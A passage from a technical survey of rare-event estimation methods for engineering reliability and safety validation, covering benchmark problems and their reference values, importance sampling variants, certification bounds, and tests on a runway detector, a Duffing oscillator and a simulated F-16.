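*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* uses two of the same functions and proposes subset adaptive importance sampling. The method lowers a threshold step by step, as subset simulation does, but uses several Gaussian proposals instead of Markov chains. Each proposal contributes its own best samples to the choice of the next threshold, so samples from one region cannot displace all the others at that stage. The method then assigns every sample to the proposal most likely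 to have produced it and refits each proposal to the samples assigned to it. A variant also reuses the estimates from earlier rounds, giving them less weight.

The three-region problem at $z=3$ has a reference failure probability of $3.48\times10^{-3}$, of which the lower-left region holds 27%. With six proposals and 200 samples from each per round, the typical error over 100 runs was 3.3%. It rose to 21% with two proposals, since two narrow proposals cannot easily cover three regions.

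The results on the four-branch system at $z=1$ are similar. Six proposals gave a typical error of 3.5% and two gave 34%, which is close to the 40% that the straight branches contribute. The best reported mean was $6.30\times10^{-5}$ with a coefficient of variation of 4.7%. The integral gives $6.42\times10^{-5}$, so the mean is about 2% too low, or four standard errors over 100 runs. This bias would matter only to someone who needed a very precise answer.

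In the run shown for comparison, a rival method that fits a mixture by cross-entropy found only the two curved regions. Its listed results are hard to reconcile, because a mean of $5.26\times10^{-5}$ with a coefficient of variation of 45% implies a typical error of about 41%, but the smallest error listed for it on this problem is 180%. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence than the proposed method's agreement with the exact value.

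### Public collections and their reference values

Downloadable collections of problems let users test an estimator on more than a few functions. Rprepo grew out of a workshop at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, and supplied almost thirty problems for a "Black-box Reliability Challenge" in 2019. The Python package *otbenchmark* (Fekhari, Baudin and colleagues, 2021) includes many of these. It runs a chosen estimator on 26 problems and compares each estimate with a stored reference value. Fekhari and colleagues say the benchmark is "worthless" without an accurate reference. The stored values come from numerical integration, very large crude Monte Carlo runs, the 2019 collection or older papers.

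They were right to worry, because three of the values they took from rprepo were wrong by factors of about 10, 7 and 18. The package has since replaced them. Their own results on problem RP14 suggested an error, since five methods gave estimates between $7.0\times10^{-4}$ and $9.0\times10^{-4}$ while the listed reference was $7.52\times10^{-3}$. The current value is $7.73\times10^{-4}$. Their value for the four-branch system, $2.186\times10^{-3}$, was 1.7% below the integral, about as far as the Munich value is above it.

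OpenTURNS's *Check reliability problems reference probabilities* describes how the project now tests whether each stored value lies inside a 95% interval from five minutes of crude Monte Carlo. Five minutes allows more than a billion evaluations for 18 of the 26 problems. Eight values lie outside their intervals, where one or two would be expected by chance. The discrepancies are at most 1.7%, but rounding to three digits could explain only two of them. All eight values are the same as in rprepo.

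The Monte Carlo check is least able to detect errors when the failure probability is very small. Problem RP107 is the linear threshold with ten inputs and $\beta=5$, so its failure probability is $\Phi(-5)=2.87\times10^{-7}$. The package stores $2.92\times10^{-7}$, and the Monte Carlo interval, from $2.30\times10^{-7}$ to $3.20\times10^{-7}$, is too wide to reveal the mistake. As a result, the benchmark reports a 1.8% error for the first-order reliability method, which is exact on this problem. For the product function with a threshold of 12.5, the stored value is 5% too low and also passes the check. Both probabilities have formulas, so the stored values should be corrected with those rather than with more simulation.

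OpenTURNS's *Benchmark the reliability solvers on the problems* labels all 26 values "exact". It scores estimators by their number of correct digits, computed as the negative base-10 logarithm of the relative error. If a reference value is 2% off, an estimate equal to the true probability scores only 1.7 digits, and a slightly wrong estimate can score higher.

These references are still more than accurate enough to detect large estimator errors. One of the benchmarked methods finds a single design point and centres a Gaussian proposal there. On the three-region problem it returned $2.36\times10^{-3}$, about a third too low. On problem RP89, where one component fails when $x_1^2+x_2\ge8$ and the other when $x_1/5+x_2\ge6$, the search settled on the second component. Nearly all failures come from the first, at large positive or negative $x_1$, and the estimate was 76 times too low. On the four-branch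 system the method returned zero. The two curved branches tie at the origin and slope in opposite directions, so the search probably computed a zero slope there and never left its starting point.

### What reusing the same functions hides

Using the same test functions makes methods comparable, but it also limits what developers can learn from the comparison. Of the 26 problems in otbenchmark, 16 have only two inputs and 20 have failure probabilities above $10^{-4}$. Failure isn't especially rare in the original four-branch system either, since crude Monte Carlo reaches a 10% error with 45,000 evaluations. If a developer adjusts the number of proposals, the share of samples to keep and the stopping rule until the estimates for such problems are accurate, those settings are tuned for two inputs and at most four regions. Gao and Karniadakis, for example, chose 20 starting components because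 that number worked in practice, but their four-region system could not show whether 20 would be enough for 30 regions.

A method that does well on one familiar test function can do badly on another. In the tests of subset adaptive importance sampling, an older method with a single proposal averaged $6.35\times10^{-5}$ on the four-branch system, 1% below the exact value. On the linear threshold with 80 inputs, the easiest problem in the literature for many methods, it averaged $5.56\times10^{-12}$ instead of $2.33\times10^{-4}$. The directional method in the polygon test also did well on one problem and badly on another.

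Generating new problems is a cheap way to make such tuning harder. The four-branch system can have a different constant in each branch, with curved boundaries at distances $a_1$ and $a_2$ and straight ones at $b_1$ and $b_2$. As long as all four are positive, the failure probability is still a single integral:

$$p=\Phi(-b_1)+\Phi(-b_2)+\int_{-b_1}^{b_2}\varphi(v)\left[\Phi\!\left(-a_1-\tfrac{v^2}{5}\right)+\Phi\!\left(-a_2-\tfrac{v^2}{5}\right)\right]dv$$

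Rotating the system by a random angle leaves this value unchanged, because the Gaussian distribution is the same in every direction. A tester can therefore generate a hundred versions with known failure probabilities, let the developer tune the estimator on half of them and score it on the rest. Some versions will have one dominant region and others four similar ones, so an estimator that relies on the original system's symmetry will do visibly worse. The tester can extend this procedure to hundreds of inputs by using random half-spaces, with the union estimator as the reference.

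## A failure region the estimator is never led to

Subset simulation and the cross-entropy method both move towards lower values of $g$. On the piecewise-linear function, this leads most runs in the wrong direction, even though $g$ falls all the way from the origin to the main failure region. The meatball function is harder because $g$ first rises steeply between the origin and the main failure region.

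### The meatball function

Breitung based the function on metaballs, the merging blobs of computer graphics, and Kinnear and DiazDelaO call it the meatball function. It has two standard Gaussian inputs and

$$g = \frac{30}{a^2+1}+\frac{20}{b^2+1}-5,\qquad a=\frac{4(u_1+2)^2}{9}+\frac{u_2^2}{25},\qquad b=\frac{(u_1-2.5)^2}{4}+\frac{(u_2-0.5)^2}{25}$$

Typical inputs lie near a saddle between two peaks of the safety margin $g$, which is about 8 at the origin. To the left, $g$ rises to almost 26 at $(-2, 0)$ and then falls to zero at the design point, $(-4.26, 0)$. To the right, it rises to about 15 and reaches zero just beyond $u_1 = 5$. Upwards and downwards, $g$ does not rise first, but the boundary is more than 5 from the origin. Failing inputs surround the safe area, so the failure region is connected, but nearly all of its probability lies in separate patches on the four sides. Numerical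 integration gives a total failure probability of $1.13\times10^{-5}$, about 98% of it on the left.

Because of the hill on the left, subset simulation discards almost every draw that could lead to the failure region there. If it keeps the best 10% of its first draws, the cut-off is near $g = 7.4$, and a draw on the left passes only if $u_1$ is below about $-3.65$, which happens for roughly one draw in 7,000. On the piecewise-linear function, by contrast, half of the draws in the first level were on the correct side.

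Kinnear and DiazDelaO ran two such methods 100 times each and compared the estimates with a reference value of $1.12\times10^{-5}$ from $10^8$ crude Monte Carlo draws. They added inputs using the same embedding as for the piecewise-linear function. The table gives mean estimates in units of $10^{-6}$, so the reference value is 11.2 in these units.

| Inputs | Sequential importance sampling: mean | Coefficient of variation | Improved cross-entropy: mean | Coefficient of variation |
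|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.01 | 5.22 | 11.0 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 8.49 | 4.06 | 1.66 | 9.95 |
| 300 | 11.3 | 3.50 | 3.48 | 9.93 |

If $k$ runs out of 100 return the same value and the rest return practically nothing, the coefficient of variation is $\sqrt{(100-k)/k}$. The two-input value of 5.22 therefore corresponds to three or four successful runs. Kinnear and DiazDelaO call the two-input mean a large underestimate, but its standard error is 52%, so the 28% shortfall could easily be chance. The mean with 300 inputs is excellent, but its standard error is 35%, so that could be chance too. The real problem is the spread, because each two-input run used about 14,700 evaluations of $g$, and crude Monte Carlo with that many draws would have a coefficient of variation of only 2.5.

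Improved cross-entropy works well with two inputs, at about 31,000 evaluations per run. With 100 inputs, its coefficient of variation over 100 runs is 9.95, or $\sqrt{99}$, so a single run supplied almost the entire total. That run must have returned about $1.7\times10^{-4}$, fifteen times the true value. Kinnear and DiazDelaO tried several numbers of mixture components and reported the best, which was four. Niching importance sampling, which searches away from the places it has already explored, came within 3% of the reference in all three cases.

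### A system altered where nobody looks

A search that starts beyond the left-hand hill would still find the meatball's main region, since $g$ falls from there on. A change to a simpler system removes even that clue. The original system has $g = 4-u_1$ and a failure probability of $\Phi(-4) = 3.17\times10^{-5}$. The altered one has

$$g = \begin{cases}4-u_1 & u_2>-3.5\\ -1 & u_2\le-3.5\end{cases}$$

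The added region contributes $\Phi(-3.5) = 2.33\times10^{-4}$, which raises the failure probability to $2.64\times10^{-4}$, or 8.3 times the original. The two functions are identical above $u_2 = -3.5$, so evaluations there give no information about the added failures.

The three pipes with different lower limits showed that a fixed proposal can give the same output for different systems. The same can happen with an estimator that adapts. As long as no input falls in the added region, both systems return the same values of $g$, so an estimator run on each with the same random numbers chooses the same inputs and gives the same output. The estimate misses 88% of the failure probability, so it would be unacceptable even under probabilistic efficiency, which allows small omissions.

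Let $h$ be the chance that a run on the original system tries at least one input with $u_2\le-3.5$, and count an estimate as good if it is within a factor of 2.8 of the true value. No number is good for both systems, so

$$P_{\text{original}}(\text{good}) + P_{\text{altered}}(\text{good}) \le 1 + h$$

An estimator that gives good estimates in 95% of runs on both systems must have $h\ge0.9$. This means that at least 90% of its runs on the original system must visit a region where that system has no failures.

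An estimator can also sample the region with little effect on its estimate. Take importance sampling with a Gaussian proposal at $(4, 0)$. The shift leaves the distribution of $u_2$ unchanged, so about two of every 10,000 draws land in the added region. Their weights are typically around 0.0003 because most of them have $u_1$ near 4. Together, these draws usually change the estimate by only about 1%. A user would notice them in a plot of the failing draws, but not from the estimate and its error bar alone.

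### What the argument proves

An estimator that happens to check $u_2\le-3.5$ could still miss added failures placed elsewhere. The $u_2$ axis can be divided into 4,300 strips of equal probability, each about as likely as the added region, and the failures can be placed in any one of them. A run with $n$ evaluations enters at most $n$ strips, so for some strip, the probability of entering it is at most $n/4{,}300$, which is 23% for 1,000 evaluations. Any estimator therefore needs at least 3,870 evaluations to reach $h = 0.9$ for every strip. Crude Monte Carlo needs about 9,900.

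If $g$ can be any function, no method can reliably detect an unknown region of probability $q$ with far fewer than $1/q$ evaluations. Rare-event methods are designed to avoid needing that many, so none of them can guarantee this reduction for every system. Breitung similarly argued, informally, that however many samples subset simulation uses, someone can construct a harder example, until the effort equals that of a full crude Monte Carlo analysis.

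The argument is about the worst case, in which the system fails in the strip that the given estimator is least likely to visit. It doesn't show that any particular bridge has a hidden failure region, or that estimates for real systems are usually wrong. There is no reason to expect real systems to fail exactly in that strip, so an estimator that follows $g$ may be far better than crude Monte Carlo on the systems engineers meet. The argument also assumes that the estimator learns about the system only from values of $g$ at the inputs it tries. Someone who can read the equations, test components separately or rule out sudden jumps has more information.

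### What ordinary draws can rule out

Crude Monte Carlo needs no assumption about $g$. If an unknown region has probability $q$, the chance that $n$ independent draws all miss it is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{3}{q}$$

For $q = 2.33\times10^{-4}$, the tester needs about 12,900 draws. If none of them fails outside the known region, the tester can exclude an added region of probability $q$ with 95% confidence, because a run this long would miss such a region only one time in twenty. The same number of draws is enough for any number of inputs, any shape of region, or several small regions with a combined probability of $q$. A single failure outside the known region raises the requirement to about 20,400 draws.

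A tester can combine this limit with a rare-event method by using the method for the known region and ordinary draws for everything else. For the original system, 12,900 clean draws give an upper limit of $3.2\times10^{-5}+2.3\times10^{-4} = 2.6\times10^{-4}$, which equals the failure probability of the altered system. Showing that the failure probability outside the known region is at most a tenth of that inside it would take about 950,000 clean draws.

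Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, combine the two kinds of draw in one formula. A viable initial set is a set of starting states from which a controlled machine should keep to its specification, and they want an upper limit on the probability that it does not. They first train a statistical model to find where failures are likely. A share $\alpha$ of the draws then comes from that area and the rest from the original distribution, so no importance weight can exceed $W = 1/(1-\alpha)$. With $N$ draws, the following limit holds with confidence $1-\beta$:

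$$p \le \bar Z+\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}}+\frac{7\,W\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}$$

Here $\bar Z$ is the usual importance sampling estimate and $\hat V$ is the sample variance of the weighted results. (The theorem as printed puts the last term under the square root, but the final line of the proof has it outside.) The limit doesn't rely on $\hat V$ being accurate, as an ordinary error bar does. The last term allows for large weights that the run has not yet drawn.

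Suppose half of 10,000 draws on the original and altered systems come from the proposal at $(4, 0)$, and no draw happens to land in the added region. The 95% upper confidence limit on the failure probability is then about 0.0018. This limit is correct for both systems, but it is 55 times the true value for the original.

The last term also means that the method needs many draws when failures are rare. Even if a run finds no failures, an even split needs about 74,000 draws to bring the limit down to $2.33\times10^{-4}$, nearly six times as many as crude Monte Carlo. The guarantee is valid without assumptions because the method still uses on the order of $1/p$ evaluations.

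The method has a clearer advantage when failures are fairly common. In a test on a simulated quadrotor that had to stay within a height range, Dietrich and colleagues obtained an upper limit of 0.0138 from a million draws with $\beta = 10^{-6}$. Crude Monte Carlo gave 0.0143, and a reference run of $10^8$ draws put the failure probability at 0.0137. The region their model had learned missed some failures, but the limit still held because the remaining draws covered the whole set. The margin of 0.0001 is smaller than would be expected on average, since even a perfect model would leave an average margin of about 0.0002 with these settings. Their other example, a car braking behind another, has a failure probability of 0.00845, so neither test involves a truly rare event.

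### Clearing the space around the origin

A tester who knows that no failure lies close to the origin can do much better. In *Approximation of Failure Probability Using Conditional Sampling*, Giesy, Crespo and Kenny expand a sphere or box around the expected input until it touches the nearest failing point. No failure lies inside the shape, so the probability that an input falls outside it is an upper bound on the failure probability. For simple shapes, this bound can be calculated with a formula.

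They tested the idea on a linear threshold with four standard Gaussian inputs at distance $r = 5.9978$, for which the failure probability is $10^{-9}$. The upper bound is

$$P(\|u\|\ge r) = e^{-r^2/2}\left(1+\frac{r^2}{2}\right) = 2.93\times10^{-7}$$

This bound is 293 times the true failure probability. Sampling only outside the sphere gives a better estimate, which is the bound multiplied by the fraction of draws that fail. On average, one draw in 293 fails. In 100 runs of 100,000 draws each, the estimate was within 10% of the true value 92 times, and the 95% confidence interval contained the true value 93 times.

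The bound and the estimate are both valid only if the search has found the nearest failing point. On the altered system, a search that follows $g$ from the origin goes to $(4, 0)$ and misses the closer failures at $(0, -3.5)$. The supposed bound is then $e^{-8} = 3.4\times10^{-4}$. This is above the true probability of $2.64\times10^{-4}$, but only by luck, since it would have been too low if the added region had started at $(0, -3.3)$. Sampling outside the sphere would expose the mistake, because about 19% of those draws fall in the added region. Giesy and colleagues also run a separate search for each requirement the system must meet, which helps if the added failures violate a requirement that has its own function.

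A sphere is much less useful with many inputs. For a linear threshold with 20 inputs and a distance of 6, the failure probability is still about $10^{-9}$, but the sphere's upper bound is 1.5%.

### Smoothness

The search does not have to be perfect if there is a limit on how fast $g$ can change. If $g$ never changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance and $g(x) = c > 0$, then there are no failures within $c/L$ of $x$. On the original system, $L = 1$ and $g = 4$ at the origin, so a single evaluation there proves that the circle of radius 4 contains no failures and that the failure probability is at most $3.4\times10^{-4}$. The limit also rules out the altered system, because no finite $L$ allows the jump in its $g$.

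Engineers seldom know $L$, so many use a statistical description of smoothness instead. A Gaussian process treats $g$ as a random function whose values at nearby inputs are strongly correlated. After some evaluations, it gives every untested input $u$ a probability $\pi(u)$ of failing. Sorokin and Rao (2023), in *Credible Intervals for Probability of Failure with Gaussian Processes*, turn these probabilities into an interval for the failure probability. They classify each input as failing if $\pi(u)\ge\tfrac12$, calculate the total probability $\hat P$ of the inputs in that class, and prove that

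$$|p-\hat P| \le \frac{1}{\alpha}\,E\big[\min(\pi(U),\,1-\pi(U))\big]$$

with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The expectation is the average chance of misclassifying an input drawn from the input distribution. The proof uses Markov's inequality, which says that a non-negative quantity rarely exceeds a large multiple of its mean.

The stated probability applies if $g$ is a random draw from the assumed process. If all evaluations of the altered system had $u_2>-3.5$, the data would show only a perfect slope, and a smooth process would assign a very high probability to that slope continuing. Its interval would be narrow, close to $3.2\times10^{-5}$, and would miss the true value. Sorokin and Rao warn that their results depend heavily on the choice of process. Their intervals contained the true value on five benchmark functions, usually with an error at most a tenth of what the interval allowed,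 but the rarest of those failures had a probability of 0.0074. For a probability of $3\times10^{-5}$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the average chance of misclassification would have to be below about $1.5\times10^{-6}$ just to make the half-width as small as the probability itself.

### Monotonicity

Some systems can only get worse as conditions become more extreme. For example, more wind or a larger crowd never makes the footbridge safer. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) call this property orthogonal monotonicity in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*. If an input fails, so does every input at least as extreme in each coordinate. So one safe evaluation proves that the whole box between that input and the origin is safe.

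This assumption is remarkably powerful on the original system. Four evaluations, at $(3.99, 6)$, $(3.99, -6)$, $(-6, 6)$ and $(-6, -6)$, are all safe, so failures can occur only outside the rectangle with those corners. That limits the failure probability to

$$\Phi(-3.99)+3\,\Phi(-6) = 3.30\times10^{-5}$$

which is 4% above the true value. On the altered system, two of the four evaluations fail and reveal the added region. Crude Monte Carlo needed 12,900 draws to rule that region out.

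For more complicated systems, Arief and colleagues automate the idea in a method called Deep-PrAE:

1. Run any existing rare-event method and record which inputs failed and which were safe.
2. Draw a box from the origin to each safe input. Everything outside the boxes might fail.
3. Train a neural network to separate safe from failing inputs, then shift its cut-off until every input it calls safe lies inside the boxes.
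4. Find the dominating points of the region that the network calls unsafe, and estimate its probability by importance sampling with a proposal at each point.

The unsafe region contains every real failure, so its probability is an upper bound on the failure probability even if the first step missed a failure mode. A poor network makes the bound looser but still valid. The network smooths the jagged edge of the boxes, which would otherwise produce many unnecessary dominating points. In one illustration, it reduced the number of dominating points from 64 to two.

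Their test problem, which has a known answer, has two inputs, two dominating points and failure probabilities that reach $4\times10^{-24}$ and lower. The cross-entropy method with a single Gaussian found only one of the two points and underestimated the failure probability by about 50%, usually with a reported error under 5%. Multilevel splitting underestimated it by 30% to 40%. Deep-PrAE took its first-stage samples from the same faulty cross-entropy run, but its upper bounds stayed above the true value throughout.

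Using the boxes without the network gave upper bounds up to a hundred times higher than using them with it. This is puzzling because the network's unsafe region, by construction, contains everything outside the boxes, so its probability cannot be lower than that of the region outside them. Sampling error may have inflated the box estimates, whose relative error exceeded 500% at the rarest setting. The other possibility is that the network classified some inputs outside the boxes as safe, in which case the guarantee would not apply.

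The boxes also become less useful as inputs are added. With $d$ inputs, an ordinary safe draw typically clears about $e^{-d}$ of the points with the same combination of signs, which is 14% for two inputs and one part in three million for 15. In the talk *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning*, Arief (2025) listed as limitations the loose bounds in high dimensions and the difficulty of guaranteeing that the unsafe region contains every failure. Arief recommends the method when an upper bound is enough and advises against it when the task needs an accurate failure rate.

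Monotonicity can also be false for ordinary physical reasons. A structure may shake dangerously at one stiffness and be safe when softer or stiffer, because only the middle value resonates with the load. If the altered system failed only for $u_2$ between $-4.5$ and $-3.5$, all four corner evaluations would be safe and the supposed upper bound of $3.30\times10^{-5}$ would be one eighth of the true failure probability. Kinnear and DiazDelaO include a vibrating system of two masses and two springs whose failure region has two separate parts, one about three times as likely as the other. With the system embedded in 100 inputs, the improved cross-entropy method returned about a third of the reference value, and its 100 runs agreed to within about 6%.

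## Small test problems for tools that validate aircraft and automated vehicles

Engineers can rarely prove that the software in an aircraft or an automated vehicle is monotonic or smooth. It may contain a neural network or a planner that switches between rules, and often a tester can only feed it inputs and observe the result. Searching for failures in such a system is called safety validation. Safety validation tools also need test problems, and most of the problems in use are small.

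### Three tasks

Corso and colleagues divide safety validation into three tasks. Falsification means finding any failing input. Most-likely failure analysis means finding the failing input with the highest density, which is the design point. Failure probability estimation means integrating the density over the whole failure region:

$$\text{find any } x\in F,\qquad x^*=\arg\max_{x\in F} f(x),\qquad p=\int_F f(x)\,dx$$

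The first two are search problems, so an ordinary optimiser can attempt them. For the second, the Stanford AI Lab suggests adding a term to the optimiser's cost function that rewards likely inputs. The third requires information about the whole failure region, including parts that a search would not need to visit.

Three invented systems with two standard Gaussian inputs show how little you can tell about a system's failure probability from its most likely failure. The first fails when $u_1\ge4$, the second fails everywhere outside a circle of radius 4 centered at the origin, and the third fails only inside a disc of radius 0.1 that touches that circle from the outside at $(4,0)$. In all three, no failing input is more likely than $(4,0)$, but the failure probabilities are $3.2\times10^{-5}$, $3.4\times10^{-4}$ and about $1.1\times10^{-6}$, respectively.

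A tool can find many failures without showing how much risk remains. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that the remaining risk is unknown even after a set of test scenarios fully meets a coverage criterion. They cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure once in 5,000 years on average. Fixing many of those may improve safety less than fixing a few faults that cause a failure every five years.

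### Bayesian Safety Validation

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, by Robert Moss and three co-authors at Stanford and the aviation company Xwing, describes one method for all three tasks. It works even if the system reports only whether it failed, whereas subset simulation and the usual cross-entropy method need a numerical measure of how close the system came to failing.

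The method fits a surrogate, a fast statistical model that stands in for the slow system. It turns each pass or fail into a negative or positive number on the log-odds scale, fits a Gaussian process to those numbers and converts the predictions back. For every input $x$ the surrogate then gives a predicted chance of failure $s(x)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$. In round $t$, three rules each choose one test of the real system:

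1. Exploration picks the input with the highest $\sigma(x)\,f(x)^{1/(\alpha t)}$, where $\alpha$ is a constant. It favours inputs that are both uncertain and likely.
2. Boundary refinement picks the highest $\big[s(x)(1-s(x))+0.1\,\sigma(x)\big]\,f(x)^{1/(\alpha t)}$. The product $s(1-s)$ peaks at $s=\tfrac12$, where the surrogate places the edge of the failure region.
3. Failure sampling draws an input at random from the part of the input distribution where $s(x)+0.1\,\sigma(x)\ge\tfrac12$.

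The exponent $1/(\alpha t)$ shrinks with each round, so later rounds can select unlikely inputs. A density of $10^{-8}$ almost rules out an input when the exponent is 1, but only multiplies its score by 0.83 when the exponent is 0.01.

After the last round, the method lays a grid of 500 by 500 points over the two inputs and adds up the density at the points that the surrogate predicts will fail:

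$$\hat p=\frac{\sum_i f(x_i)\,\mathbf 1\{s(x_i)\ge\tfrac12\}}{\sum_i f(x_i)}$$

This takes 250,000 evaluations of the surrogate and none of the real system. The result has no sampling error, so any error comes from the grid or from inputs the surrogate misclassifies. With six inputs, the same grid would need about $1.6\times10^{16}$ points. Moss and colleagues suggest adaptive importance sampling for such cases.

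### Three synthetic problems

They tested the method on three problems with two inputs each. The problem called Representative has a single elliptical failure region, chosen to resemble that of a runway detector they wanted to validate. Squares has two separate square failure regions, one less likely than the other. Mixture uses Himmelblau's function, which has four minima and is a standard test for optimisers. At the chosen threshold, two of the minima share a failure region, so Mixture has three failure regions.

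Moss and colleagues had the true failure probabilities but published only the relative errors. Integrating their definitions gives failure probabilities of about $4.3\times10^{-8}$ for Representative and 0.09 for Mixture, so failure is a rare event only in Representative. Crude Monte Carlo has about a 1% chance of finding any failures in 252,500 draws on Representative, and it found none.

The table compares three ways of choosing 999 tests, all with the same surrogate and final calculation. Accuracy is the share of the input space that the surrogate classifies correctly.

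| Problem | Choice of tests | Tests that failed | Density of likeliest failure found | Accuracy | Error of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | Regular grid | 34% | $5.6\times10^{-8}$ | 99.3% | 58% |
| Representative | Uniform random | 34% | $4.0\times10^{-8}$ | 99.2% | 26% |
| Representative | Three rules | 59% | $5.8\times10^{-8}$ | 99.98% | 0.7% |
| Squares | Regular grid | 4.4% | 0.0020 | 98.9% | 26% |
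| Squares | Uniform random | 5.3% | 0.0009 | 99.1% | 17% |
| Squares | Three rules | 48% | 0.0025 | 100% | 0.7% |
| Mixture | Regular grid | 4.8% | 0.035 | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| Mixture | Uniform random | 5.8% | 0.036 | 98.7% | 4.9% |
| Mixture | Three rules | 46% | 0.038 | 99.8% | 0.1% |

On Representative, the regular grid did nearly as well as the three rules at the second task, finding the most likely failure. That failure has a density of $6.9\times10^{-8}$, and both came close to it. But the grid's estimate of the failure probability was off by 58%. Uniform random tests had less than half that error, even though their surrogate was slightly less accurate than the grid's.

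This is because nearly all of the failure probability lies in a thin strip along one side of the ellipse. The density there changes so fast that moving the boundary by 0.24, half the grid spacing, changes the failure probability by almost a factor of three. Errors elsewhere in the input space hardly matter. Failures are common in Mixture, so errors matter far less there, and the regular grid did almost as well as the three rules.

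A second experiment used each rule alone, with only 90 tests on Squares and five repetitions.

| Rules used | Tests that failed | Density of likeliest failure found | Error of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 4.4% | 0.0003 | 4.4% |
| Boundary refinement | 41% | 0.0003 | 94% |
| Failure sampling | 71% | 0.0019 | 22% |
| All three | 30% | 0.0024 | 3.6% |

Failure sampling was the best at finding failures, but its probability estimate was five times worse than that of exploration, which found hardly any. Boundary refinement alone tends to trace the edge of the first region it reaches and sample little of the other. The results also qualify the claim by Moss and colleagues that a method that estimates the failure probability also accomplishes the other two tasks. Exploration alone gave a good estimate, but the likeliest failure it found had only an eighth of the density of the one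 found with all three rules. Five repetitions are too few to tell whether 3.6% is really better than 4.4%.

In another test system, the same input can lead to different outcomes. An agent has to stop near the origin but can locate itself well only in a distant lit area, and the rare failure is that it never stops. Here the method weights the observed outcomes instead of using the grid. The reference failure probability of $4.1\times10^{-4}$ comes from 100,000 ordinary runs, or about 41 failures. Its standard error is about 16%, so it can rule out only large errors in the method's estimate.

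### The runway detector

The real application is a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image during the approach. The inputs are the glide slope angle, which Moss and colleagues model as a Gaussian with mean 3 degrees and standard deviation 0.5 degrees, and the distance to the runway, up to four nautical miles. A flight simulator draws the image, and the system fails if the network does not detect the runway.

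Out of 999 tests, 571 failed, and the surrogate showed several separate failure regions. The estimated failure probability was $5.8\times10^{-3}$ and had settled after about 400 tests. The true value is unknown, and the estimate's stability is only weak evidence that it is accurate, because an estimate also stops changing when the method has missed a failure region and stopped testing near it.

The synthetic problems provide relevant but indirect evidence. Representative imitates the general shape of the detector's failure region, but it has one region where the detector has several, and its failures are about 130,000 times rarer. A direct check would have been feasible, since at a failure probability near 0.006, about 17,000 ordinary simulator runs would give a reference value with an error of 10%. The method's main advantage here is that it used only 999 runs. Moss and colleagues stress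 that the estimated failure probability depends heavily on the assumed distribution of approaches. They say the work is supplementing the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

### Mixtures of low-rank Gaussians

A vehicle whose sensors make an error at every moment has many more than two inputs. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025) adapts importance sampling to hundreds of inputs. The usual mixture of Gaussians needs a full covariance matrix for each component, which has 20,100 separate entries when there are 200 inputs. In the paper's experiments, the cross-entropy method keeps 2,000 of 10,000 draws per round and divides them among eight components, so each matrix is fitted to about 250 draws.

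Their alternative restricts each covariance matrix to the form

$$C=\sigma^2 I+WW^\top$$

where $W$ has one row per input and only eight columns. The component can stretch in eight directions and has the same spread $\sigma$ in all the others, which takes about 1,600 numbers instead of 20,100. Unlike the method of Uribe and colleagues, which finds the important directions from the gradient of $g$, this one learns them from the draws.

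The first of the three test systems, Branches, has four flat failure boundaries. Let $A$ be the sum of all $d$ inputs divided by $\sqrt d$, and let $B$ be the sum of the first half minus the sum of the second half, also divided by $\sqrt d$. The system fails if $|A|$ or $|B|$ is at least 3.5. The second is a Duffing oscillator, a mass on a nonlinear spring. A random force shakes the mass for two seconds, and the system fails if the mass ends up too far to either side.

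The third is a simulated F-16 fighter that starts in a dive at 950 feet. An automatic system levels the wings and then pulls up, while the sensors for roll and pitch drift at random. The aircraft fails if it hits the ground or pulls up so hard that it stalls. Kruse and colleagues computed all the reference values with crude Monte Carlo. The table gives the mean error against these values over 50 runs, for proposals fitted by cross-entropy and by sequential importance sampling.

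| System | Inputs | Reference value | Low-rank, cross-entropy | Low-rank, sequential | Full, cross-entropy | Full, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branches | 40 | $9.55\times10^{-4}$ | −2.4% | −4.3% | −99.7% | −5.3% |
| Branches | 60 | $9.33\times10^{-4}$ | +0.1% | −0.3% | −99.9% | +20% |
| Oscillator | 100 | $9.55\times10^{-4}$ | −1.2% | −0.8% | −99.9% | −82% |
| Oscillator | 200 | $9.39\times10^{-4}$ | +0.4% | −0.3% | −99.9% | −99.9% |
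| F-16 | 202 | $6.11\times10^{-4}$ | −49% | −64% | −99.9% | −99.8% |

Branches has an exact answer that makes its reference values unnecessary. $A$ and $B$ are independent standard Gaussians for any even $d$, so

$$p=1-\big(1-2\,\Phi(-3.5)\big)^2=9.303\times10^{-4}$$

The two reference values for Branches should therefore be equal, and the one for 40 inputs is 2.7% too high. The low-rank cross-entropy estimate for 40 inputs differs from the exact value by only 0.2%, so almost all of its reported error comes from the reference value. Individual runs used 30,000 draws each and varied by about 2%. Crude Monte Carlo would need about three million draws for the same precision.

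The F-16 results are much worse. The low-rank cross-entropy proposals used 69,000 draws on average and underestimated the failure probability by half, with a large spread between runs. Crude Monte Carlo with the same number of draws would produce about 42 failures and an error of 15%. Low-rank proposals clearly beat full ones on this system, but crude Monte Carlo beats both, the opposite of what the Branches and oscillator results alone would lead one to expect.

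### A coverage score that rewards the wrong proposal

Kruse and colleagues also scored how well each proposal covers the failures. They took failing draws from crude Monte Carlo and defined a neighbourhood around each one that extends to its nearest few failures. The coverage score is the share of neighbourhoods that contain at least one draw from the proposal. Unlike the mode coverage used for systems with known regions, it doesn't require a list of the failure modes.

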